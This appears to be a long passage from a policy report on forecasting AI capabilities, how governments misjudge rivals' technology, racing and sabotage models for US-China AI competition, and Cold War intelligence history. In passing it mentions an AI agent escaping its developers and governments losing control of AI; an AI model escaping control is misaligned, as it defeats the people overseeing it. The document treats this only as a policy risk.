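A less dramatic explanation comes from gw (2026), who argues in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, so that two years of ordinary research progress arrived at once. In that case, the fast rate of progress should not last. One company's data cannot show whether this is a catch-up or a lasting acceleration, or how the rest of the industry is doing.

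Pretraining is also only part of what makes a model capable. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about equal pretraining losses. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from later reinforcement learning. The reverse may be happening now, since METR noted in December that OpenAI's pretraining figures break their trend while general capability indexes, including Epoch AI's, do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing out more text as they work.

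Companies' accounts of their own research are a third kind of evidence. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But the following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

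METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic, which it estimated was advancing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The findings on DeepMind and Anthropic are compatible, since the companies may be moving at different speeds, but a forecast for the whole field should not rest on either one.

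Better statistics would not remove all of this uncertainty. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as a forecast of capability milestones but became an audit of why the published record could not support one. A projected date means little if the tests used to track progress were not comparable, and developers and testers keep replacing tests that have become too easy.

### What governments have said

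On 18 March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, presented the intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment to the Senate. In her *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), she called China the most capable competitor in AI and said that AI capabilities were "rapidly advancing". She gave no estimate of what AI would be able to do by any date, though she did forecast that the number of missiles threatening the United States would rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

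The written assessment did give AI more space than before. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies described AI in 2024 as "moving into its industrial age", and in 2026 as a defining technology of the century, already used to influence targeting in war. They also judged that Beijing aims to replace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030, as The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* notes, but that judgment is about China's ambitions and gives little indication of how good anyone's AI will be in 2030.

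The public version of the 2026 intelligence assessment says almost nothing about the pace of AI progress. This avoids a wrong forecast but leaves Congress without a date to plan for. Classified versions may contain forecasts. Even hawkish critics did not object to the omission. *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (Montgomery and Yang, 2026) argues that the agencies underestimate America's adversaries, mainly on cyber operations and Taiwan, but approves of the assessment's treatment of AI.

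Other governments have been more specific, though about different things:

- *China.* The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets for the use of AI agents and smart devices, of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. These are goals for adoption, and they could be met with today's models.
- *Britain.* The UK AI Security Institute came closest to measuring pace. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year.
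- *The European Union.* In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it the following year.

Von der Leyen's remark shows how much an official expectation can change within one seven-year budget period. Her prediction is also nearly impossible to verify, because there is no agreed test for whether AI has begun to "approach human reasoning". The British estimate is more useful because anyone can check whether the doubling continues, but it covers only one skill.

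All these governments may miss the strongest models, because companies may keep them internal for months. OpenAI's published chart included a model that it used only internally. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, explains in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the decision to publish took some thought because the figures help competitors. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own curve, but he notes that laboratories rarely share such data. Only the companies can see how much of their research AI now does, too. Sarma and colleagues consider this share the most important leading indicator of a sudden jump, and think outsiders' estimates of it will be far less reliable.

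Slow reporting makes the problem worse. Suppose a company keeps its best model private for three months and a government reviews the field once a year. The government's information is three months old on the day of the review and fifteen months old just before the next one. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every six months, AI will by then be able to complete tasks nearly six times (2^(15/6)) as long as the last review showed.

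### Fast machines and slow institutions

Informed people now disagree by decades about how fast AI will progress. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a company's entire staff of AI researchers some time in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that it could automate all white-collar work before 2028. The view has reached the defence press, where Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported on experts who think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

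The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is far more cautious. Its median date for AI that beats most professionals at nearly all non-physical work is 2050. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results, and it had underestimated AI's results on most of the benchmarks already scored. Lifland and colleagues rely more on METR's estimate for Anthropic than on any other evidence, and have changed their dates several times.

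In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that the timing of new capabilities is the right thing to forecast. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, and open-ended ones. Test scores partly support this. In autumn 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier but only a fifth of the freelance projects. Fable 5.2 then doubled the freelance score within months, so open-ended work may lag behind mathematics but still be within AI's reach.

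How soon an AI capability has practical effects depends on who must change to use it. A hospital or an army must retrain staff, rewrite rules and win approval, so Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are probably right to expect delay there. An AI company can use its own models for research without anyone else's permission. If that research speeds up enough, capabilities could advance a long way while economic statistics barely move, and a government that relied on those statistics would notice the progress late. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence.

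Criminals can use new AI models without waiting for institutions to adopt them. Gabbard told the Senate that in August 2025 attackers used an AI tool to extort governments, hospitals and religious institutions. A government can therefore expect some harms to keep pace with the models, even if its ministries are slow to adopt them and so delay most of the benefits.

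## How would misjudgements affect competition over AI?

A government that misjudges a rival's AI will base its policies on the mistake. The damage depends on which government is wrong and whether it overrates or underrates its rival. At the end of 2026, the United States leads China by a few months by most measurements.

| | Underrates the other side | Overrates the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | Relaxes and loosens its controls, then rushes to respond when the rival surprises it | Races, and spends less time on safety |
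| **Follower** | Refuses limits that it would otherwise accept | Considers sabotage or force before the leader gets too far ahead |

Underrating a rival can lead to overrating it later. Americans who had not expected Sputnik soon expected far too many Soviet missiles. An overestimate can also come true because a government acts on it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. But if American leaders keep describing a race, China may feel compelled to join one. American analysts could then cite China's behaviour as proof that they had been right.

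The United States raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which had decided not to rush its own. The main worry about a needless AI race is that competitors would cut safety work to save time.

### How a race could erode safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this problem at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It works as follows:

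1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s wins the race, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

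Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others do. The answer depends on what the teams know:

- *Nobody knows any team's capability, including its own.* With two teams, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cut also adds ε/2 to the chance that the team causes a disaster. The two effects balance at s = µ/(2e), or µ/(en) with n teams.
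- *Each team knows only its own capability.* It chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take bigger risks.
- *Every team knows every capability.* Only the gap ∆ between the best team and the runner-up matters. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to just below s − ∆, but this is not worth doing if the leader's safety is no higher than ∆/e. The leader therefore chooses s = ∆/e.

Safety cannot exceed 1 in any of these cases. The formulas give the following chances of disaster.

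| Teams | e | µ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first row, better information raises the risk from zero to 42 per cent. Unlike an ignorant team, a team that knows its rival is close behind has a particular reason to think that a small cut in safety would change the result. The table also shows why the number of competitors matters, and a race between two governments may really be a race between half a dozen companies.

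These figures do not give governments a reason to stop studying their rivals. The first column assumes that teams do not know even their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, but companies now know a good deal about their own models. The useful comparison is therefore between the last two columns. Learning about the rival raises the risk by nine points in the first row and lowers it by eleven in the third, where enmity is low and cutting corners brings a large advantage.

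The model also assumes that teams' beliefs about capabilities are correct. Suppose instead that e is 1 and the leader is 0.5 ahead but misjudges the gap. The rival knows the true gap and can see how careful the leader is being, and the leader cannot react in time.

| Gap the leader believes in | Leader's safety | Who wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (overrates the rival) | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
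| 0.5 (correct) | 0.5 | Leader | 50% |
| 0.7 (underrates it slightly) | 0.7 | Rival, with safety just under 0.2 | Just over 80% |
| 1 (underrates it badly) | 1 | Rival, with safety just under 0.5 | Just over 50% |

A leader that overrates its rival takes needless risks. Slightly underrating the rival is just as dangerous, because the rival can then win, but only by abandoning most of its precautions. A leader that badly underrates its rival loses the race, but the risk is roughly what it would have been anyway, because the leader's caution lets the rival win while cutting fewer precautions.

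None of these percentages is a forecast. They depend on several strong assumptions:

- *The first team to finish takes the prize.* If wide use of AI matters more than inventing it, as Jeffrey Ding argues, coming second costs less and there is less reason to cut corners.
- *Safety only slows a team down.* Customers may prefer reliable models, in which case some safety work also helps a company compete.
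- *Each team chooses once.* Real competitors can watch each other, negotiate, change course or sabotage each other's work.

The model may assume too little enmity. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Someone who took the slogan literally would have an enmity level, e, above 1, which the model excludes.

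Some people draw the opposite lesson and want the leader to race harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to spend on safety. The model partly supports him, since a leader with a larger known lead chooses more safety. But the leader in the model makes that choice because it fears a disaster as much as anyone. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration shares this fear, and point out that Aschenbrenner's plan also needs China to stand by while the United States pulls ahead.

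### When to show what you have

A follower that underrates the leader may turn down a deal that would be good for both. Political scientists explain many wars this way. Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth V. Each believes it would win a fight with probability p, at a cost of c, so it will accept any deal worth at least pV − c. A deal that satisfies both exists only if

p₁ + p₂ − 1 ≤ (c₁ + c₂)/V

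The left side is their combined overconfidence. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The leader knows it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so it wants at least 60 from a deal. A well-informed follower would accept 20, so the demands total 80 and a deal is possible. But if the follower has missed the leader's latest weapon and rates its own chances at 55 per cent, it wants 45. The demands then total 105, which is more than the prize is worth, so no deal is possible. The same arithmetic applies to a treaty on AI if each side compares the treaty with what it expects to gain from unrestrained competition.

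The leader could fix this by showing the weapon. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a 2024 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describe the dilemma. A state that shows a weapon too early lets its rival copy it or find a defence, and one that waits too long loses the chance to influence the rival. Their model of a crisis between two powers identifies three situations in which showing it makes sense:

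- *To substitute for force.* A much stronger state shows a new weapon instead of sending ships and aircraft. This works only if the rival's intelligence services notice and draw the right conclusion.
- *To reduce risk.* Two states are about equally strong, and one is gambling because it thinks it is losing. The other reveals something that makes the gamble look worse.
- *To compensate.* A state whose weapons have performed badly in another war shows off something new. Jensen and colleagues expected Russia to do this because of its setbacks in Ukraine.

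Robert Axelrod thought a state should save a secret weapon for wartime, when it would have the most effect. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argued that a state has more reason to reveal a weapon if it is not unique and the enemy would struggle to counter it. By their rule, a government should hide a method of breaking into a particular program, since the target could repair the flaw within days, but could more safely reveal that it has a model good at finding such flaws.

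Hiding every capability is also risky. Mahnken warns in *Selective Disclosure* that rivals who discount America's secret capabilities may become overconfident, perhaps enough to use force. But revealing capabilities can make rivals overestimate them, as when the Soviet air display of 1955 led the United States to expect hundreds of bombers. Jensen and colleagues note that bureaucracies tend to inflate threats and assume the worst.

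Governments do not control most of what rivals see of their country's AI. Companies release models to win customers, whether or not it suits their government's diplomacy. An open-weight model is better evidence than a military parade because rivals can test it. But they can test only what companies choose to release, so Beijing could judge American AI by its public products and underrate the models that American companies keep for themselves.

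### Sabotage and preventive war

A follower that believes the leader is about to gain a permanent advantage has a reason to act first. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to happen with superintelligence. They imagine AI that could find every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build a missile defence with no gaps, leaving rivals unable to retaliate. A state that alone had such AI could do as it liked. They note that people have considered preventive attacks over lesser threats. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

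They argue that this creates a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that bids for dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, starting with secret cyberattacks on training and going as far as strikes on data centres, so no state makes the bid. They suggest that states keep this arrangement stable by agreeing on clear steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and letting each other see what happens inside them.

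Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a project. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless activity, and they cite analysts at RAND and elsewhere who find this hard to imagine. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others say spies would soon steal whatever gave the leading state its advantage.

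Rendall and colleagues, however, point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a shift in the balance of power. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China already claims it.

A rough calculation helps to separate sabotage from war. An attack is worth making if

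q × p × L > C

where p is the chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, L what the follower would lose if it did, q the chance that the attack prevents it, and C the cost of attacking. Let L be 100. If secret sabotage costs 2 and works half the time, it is worthwhile once p exceeds 4 per cent. If bombing costs 60 and works 80 per cent of the time, p has to exceed 75 per cent. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a modest overestimate of the leader could bring sabotage, while a follower would start bombing only if it thought a decisive advantage quite likely. Sabotage is cheap, however, only as long as the victim does not retaliate.

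MAIM therefore relies on the kind of estimate that governments have repeatedly got wrong. A follower that overrates the leader may sabotage an ordinary project, and a follower that underrates the leader will not threaten a dangerous one. Followers would most need to know how much of a company's research its own AI is doing, but outsiders cannot easily tell. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who dismiss superintelligence are less likely to start a preventive war, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

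The formal arguments disagree about whether transparency reduces danger. A rival that can see that no decisive breakthrough is close should be less afraid, and so less likely to attack. But in the racing model, a rival that learns it is only slightly behind has more reason to cut corners, and so does the leader. Inspectors could partly avoid this problem by checking how a data centre is used without reporting how good its models are.

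### What each side says about the other

Much of the public argument in 2026 has been about who is to blame for the AI race. In a September essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing AI development to make it safer, and said that this would require cooperation with China. He also asked the United States to keep its chip restrictions to slow China down. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), China's foreign ministry replied by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

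China objects partly out of self-interest, since it wants the chips. But the essay gave Beijing two conflicting signals, and because Beijing already suspected the United States of trying to contain it, it would naturally believe the hostile one. President Trump, for his part, suspects that regulation would let China overtake the United States. In another Global Times article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Chinese experts said that American anxiety about China was distorting American policy.

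Rendall and colleagues give this complaint some support. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that people associated with the United States had almost entirely created the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Technology companies, which benefit if the government thinks it must compete, did much of the lobbying. But the evidence is limited to what China says and does in public, so it can't rule out a secret programme. People who feared hidden Soviet missile sites were wrong, but the Soviet bomb project was equally well hidden and did exist.

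Some think an agreement is possible despite distrust. Wagman (2026) argues in the Fortune article *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact needs only enough confidence that the other side is also constrained, which shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a conference in Beijing that there was "a growing need" for cooperation.

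### Have estimates of the gap changed policy?

The clearest test came in July 2026, when Moonshot AI and Alibaba released new models. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, published in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, Chow (2026) wrote that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks, which surprised many in Washington. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." Later measurements put the gap at about three months.

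Washington had been loosening some of its chip controls, whereas it should have tightened them soon after the surprise if the surprise had driven policy. The United States had eased restrictions on Nvidia's H200 chip by the time Trump visited Beijing in May, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Yet in July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

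The United States tightened its chip export controls in November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department restricted sales to outside data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and required licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Concern about evasion explains the November rule at least as well as concern about the gap after the July models does. Officials were already worried in June that Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries, and *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes guidance they had issued to stop it.

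The decision to resume talks also came before the July surprise. The two governments had held no official discussions on AI since 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in May to start again, although CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that at first only China announced it. American officials wanted a round devoted to AI before Xi came to Washington in September, but after many delays they had to fit the subject into trade negotiations, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed at the September summit to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November.

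The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. It would not show either government how far ahead the other was, though shared testing methods might help with that.

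Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed at the meeting to set up "minimum guardrails" and talked about superintelligence without discussing what the word meant.

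Neither leader has agreed to a pause. Trump has said that the United States is ahead and should not slow down because it must stay ahead. He has also said that regulation could let China take the lead. He therefore reaches the same policy whether the lead is comfortable or fragile, so a more accurate estimate of the gap would probably not change it, just as better estimates would probably not have changed Eisenhower's satellite policy.

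## What has helped states judge foreign technology better?

Governments have tried several ways to get better estimates of foreign technology, and some have a record that can be checked, though a better estimate does not always change a leader's mind. The clearest success came in September 1949, when the US Air Force detected airborne debris from a Soviet atomic bomb while CIA analysts were still forecasting one for 1953.

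### Catching the debris

An atomic explosion above ground releases radioactive particles that the wind carries across borders. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, told the Army Air Forces to detect foreign atomic tests. By the spring of 1949 a rough network was operating, with weather aircraft carrying filters over the northern Pacific. On 3 September, as Burr recounts, one of them flew from Japan to Alaska, where technicians found radioactivity on its filters. This was the network's 112th alert, and the other 111 had natural causes, such as earthquakes.

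The Air Force sent up more aircraft and gave samples to a private laboratory, Tracerlab, and to Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory. It also alerted the British, who had no routine sampling flight due until 14 September, and their aircraft picked up more traces. The US Navy found traces in rainwater that it was secretly collecting in Alaska and Washington. Weather records placed the explosion between 27 and 29 August, and the chemistry of the samples indicated a plutonium bomb. Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it happened.

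Chemists can date such debris because its isotopes decay at different known rates. If the ratio of a fast-decaying isotope to a slow one was R₀ at the explosion and is R in the sample, the age of the debris is

t = ln(R₀/R) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two decay rates. With half-lives of 10 and 50 days, for example, a ratio that has fallen to a third of its original value means that the bomb went off about 20 days earlier. Los Alamos put the age of its samples at probably a month or less.

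The CIA's forecast had depended on guesses about Soviet ore, equipment and methods, and a mistake about any of them could make the predicted date wrong by years. Radioactive decay works the same way in every country, so the chemists did not need to know how the Soviets had organised their project. Several laboratories could also check one another's results.

The 111 false alarms did little harm because an alert led only to more sampling, not to a change in policy. Any agency can use the same two steps, testing each warning before changing policy. Suppose an agency has 45 warnings, of which nine are right. If a follow-up test confirms 90 per cent of the right warnings and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, about eight right warnings and two wrong ones remain. The share of warnings that are right rises from 20 to about 80 per cent.

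Detection reveals a foreign technology only after the rival has used it. It gave no advance notice of the Soviet test and did not show how many bombs would follow. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviets could already deliver atomic bombs to the north-western United States, but even by the end of 1951 the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons.

The discovery was one of the reasons for NSC 68, an April 1950 government report calling for a huge increase in military spending. Stalin had kept the test secret partly to avoid provoking the Americans into speeding up their own programme. But Timothy McDonnell, writing in the roundtable by Jackson and colleagues, notes that Truman had ordered a study of expanding that programme in July 1949, before the test, so the discovery probably sped up a change already under way.

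### Reorganising the CIA

The CIA had created an Office of Scientific Intelligence on 31 December 1948 to bring together the people who collected scientific information and those who analysed it. The office did not correct the forecast in the eight months before the Soviet test. In October 1949 the agency's director added a committee to coordinate scientific intelligence across the government. According to the CIA's history of the office, the armed services wanted to keep weapons intelligence to themselves, and after a long struggle a new directive dissolved the committee in August 1952, except for its nuclear subcommittee.

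The CIA also abolished its estimates office in late 1950. Steury writes that the main specific reason given was the mistake about the Soviet bomb. The host of SpyCast (2026) introduced an interview about the academics who reshaped CIA analysis by saying they had revolutionised the agency in one year.

The next big test for the reformed system was the hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, which gets energy from fusing light atoms. Three CIA documents record what analysts expected: a draft of *Soviet Capabilities for Attack on the US through Mid-1955* (1953), *NIE-65* (1953) and the *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1953).

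| Date | Judgement |
|---|---|
| 2 March 1953 | No evidence of development. Field tests are possible by mid-1954, and it would be unsafe to rule out a workable weapon by mid-1955 |
| 9 June 1953 | The Soviets may test thermonuclear reactions by mid-1953, using what the spy Klaus Fuchs gave them. A full-scale device based on his information is very unlikely before mid-1954 |
| 9 August 1953 | A field test is possible at any time, but there is no evidence of a high-priority effort |

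In their August judgement, the analysts were responding to Georgy Malenkov, the Soviet premier, who had just claimed that his country had the hydrogen bomb. They thought this might be "pure propaganda", but the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device three days later. According to United Press' *Soviets Report Blast While Counseling West Not to Become Alarmed*, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that information about the test reached the United States that night.

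The size of the error depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The Wilson Center says the Soviet test shocked the United States by coming only nine months after the first American one. But *Soviet Thermonuclear Development* explains that the American device was a true superbomb, while the Soviet one had a different design and a much lower yield. The Soviets first tested a two-stage device, the kind the Americans had used, in late 1955 (the National Security Archive has published an eyewitness's account from a series of secret CIA interviews). The Soviet Union was therefore about three years behind in testing a comparable device.

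The June forecast was right if "full-scale" meant a two-stage bomb, and nearly a year too late if the term included the August device. Even that error is much smaller than the error of almost four years in 1949. But the analysts had still treated a lack of evidence of a big Soviet effort as a reason to doubt Malenkov.

Reorganisation probably explains only part of the improvement, because the analysts also had better evidence. By March 1953 they knew something about the composition and efficiency of three Soviet bombs. They had also learned from their mistakes. They now allowed for espionage, and in the CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954) they wrote that Soviet practice often did not follow American, British or Canadian practice. They estimated that East Germany alone had supplied enough ore for 10,000 to 15,000 tons of uranium metal by the end of 1953. That was four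 to six times the entire stock and reserves the CIA had attributed to the Soviets in 1947.

They were still guessing about the plants that made uranium-235, the other material for bombs. They called the lack of evidence about Soviet capacity one of the most serious gaps in their knowledge.

In the same roundtable, Joshua Rovner suggests that teaching intelligence officers more about science, and scientists more about intelligence, may help more than reorganising agencies. The CIA later did something similar. By its own account, it shared unusually sensitive information with outside specialists at the Livermore and Sandia weapons laboratories and at companies such as TRW, and they taught its analysts how such weapons worked.

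Aerial and satellite photographs then ended the belief in a missile gap, but better data did not bring agreement. According to the CIA's history, the agencies had no disagreements in their 1959 survey of Soviet missiles but were arguing by 1964 because they had more information to interpret. Their agreement in 1959 did not mean they were right, since estimates from that period exaggerated the Soviet missile force.

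### Team B

By the mid-1970s, some of the president's outside advisers on intelligence thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. They had some reason to, since the agency had predicted too few Soviet missiles in the later 1960s. They proposed that outsiders study the same secret evidence and write a competing estimate. William Colby, the CIA's director, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in May 1976. Fandom's *Team B*, a wiki article, says that 16 experts took part in three panels. One studied defences against low-flying aircraft, another intercontinental missiles, and the third, now the best known, Soviet objectives.

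The outsiders made some reasonable criticisms. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), a sympathetic introduction to the report, lists rivalry between agencies and the habit of studying each Soviet weapon in isolation. The institute thinks American analysts still make such mistakes.

Team B's own forecasts tended to overstate the Soviet threat. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Los Angeles Times (1993) reports that there were 235. Team B was also alarmed by Soviet air defences. A later audit by Congress's audit agency, covering 1972 to 1991, found that the United States had overestimated their number and effectiveness.

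Later verdicts on Team B differ. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* accepted that an outside review was legitimate and that some technical criticisms were valid. The historian Raymond Garthoff, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, concluded from declassified records that virtually all of the criticisms "proved to be wrong". His judgement of the estimates deserves more weight because he could compare the forecasts with what happened, which the senators could not yet do.

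The senators were better placed to judge how officials had set up the exercise. They found that the panel on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion. A panel of people who already think the threat is underrated will find reasons to raise the estimate, whatever the evidence. Bush could have appointed a second panel of people who thought the threat was exaggerated, or required both sides to put probabilities on their forecasts.

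Competitive analysis can correct wrong estimates, but Team B shows that it can also create them. Team B's reports influenced policy by helping to build the case that American missiles faced a "window of vulnerability", a danger that was not real.

### Comparing both sides and keeping score

The March 1953 estimate of a Soviet attack on the United States covered only "gross capabilities". By its figures, the Soviet Union had 900 to 950 TU-4 bombers, copies of the American B-29, and could have about 90 per cent of them ready for a surprise attack. Between 20 and 25 per cent of those sent would turn back, leaving at most about 610 to 680 to continue towards American targets, mostly on one-way missions. The estimate did not allow for American fighters or poor navigation, so a president could not learn from it how many would arrive.

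Net assessment compares the two sides directly, including their plans and weaknesses. If American fighters could stop 30 per cent of 650 Soviet bombers, 455 would get through, compared with only 130 if they could stop 80 per cent. The threat from the same Soviet force could therefore vary greatly with the strength of American defences. Before 1941, a proper comparison would also have required the US Navy to fire its own torpedoes at real targets, which would have revealed their faults.

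The Pentagon set up an Office of Net Assessment in 1973. Net assessment mainly corrects one kind of estimating error, misjudging what a rival's weapon would change. Most of the office's work is secret, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it was right. In March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office closed and asked for a plan to rebuild it.

Forecasting tournaments have a much clearer record because their organisers score every answer, using the Brier score, where 0 is perfect. The Canadian government analysts scored 0.074 on the same measure for political events.

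AI has been harder to forecast. On the four AI advances that forecasters in the 2022 tournament underrated, the superforecasters' scores averaged 0.82 and the specialists' averaged 0.58. These averages make both groups look worse than they were, because they exclude every advance that did not happen. They still suggest that skill in forecasting politics does not fully carry over to a fast-moving technology.

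Scoring forecasts is useful even when they are bad, because a government can learn whether its analysts are consistently too slow, too alarmed or too unsure, and adjust their estimates. But this requires many forecasts with clear outcomes, and a first test or a secret breakthrough happens only once.

### Proposals for judging foreign AI

Most current proposals adapt these older methods to a technology that private companies develop. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, published soon after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, called for a new US centre to study foreign commercial technology and an annual public assessment of which technologies will matter. It also recommended easier contact between analysts and American companies. Analysts must clear bureaucratic hurdles first, because their agencies treat such contact as a form of intelligence collection.

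The Cold War arrangements with TRW and the weapons laboratories are a good precedent for closer contact between intelligence analysts and outside experts. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the DeepSeek surprise on too little of this contact, since researchers outside government understood Chinese progress better. But the restrictions on such contact also protect Americans from their own intelligence agencies, and a company that sells AI to the government may gain from exaggerating Chinese progress. Analysts would need to consult several companies, as well as academics who have nothing to sell.

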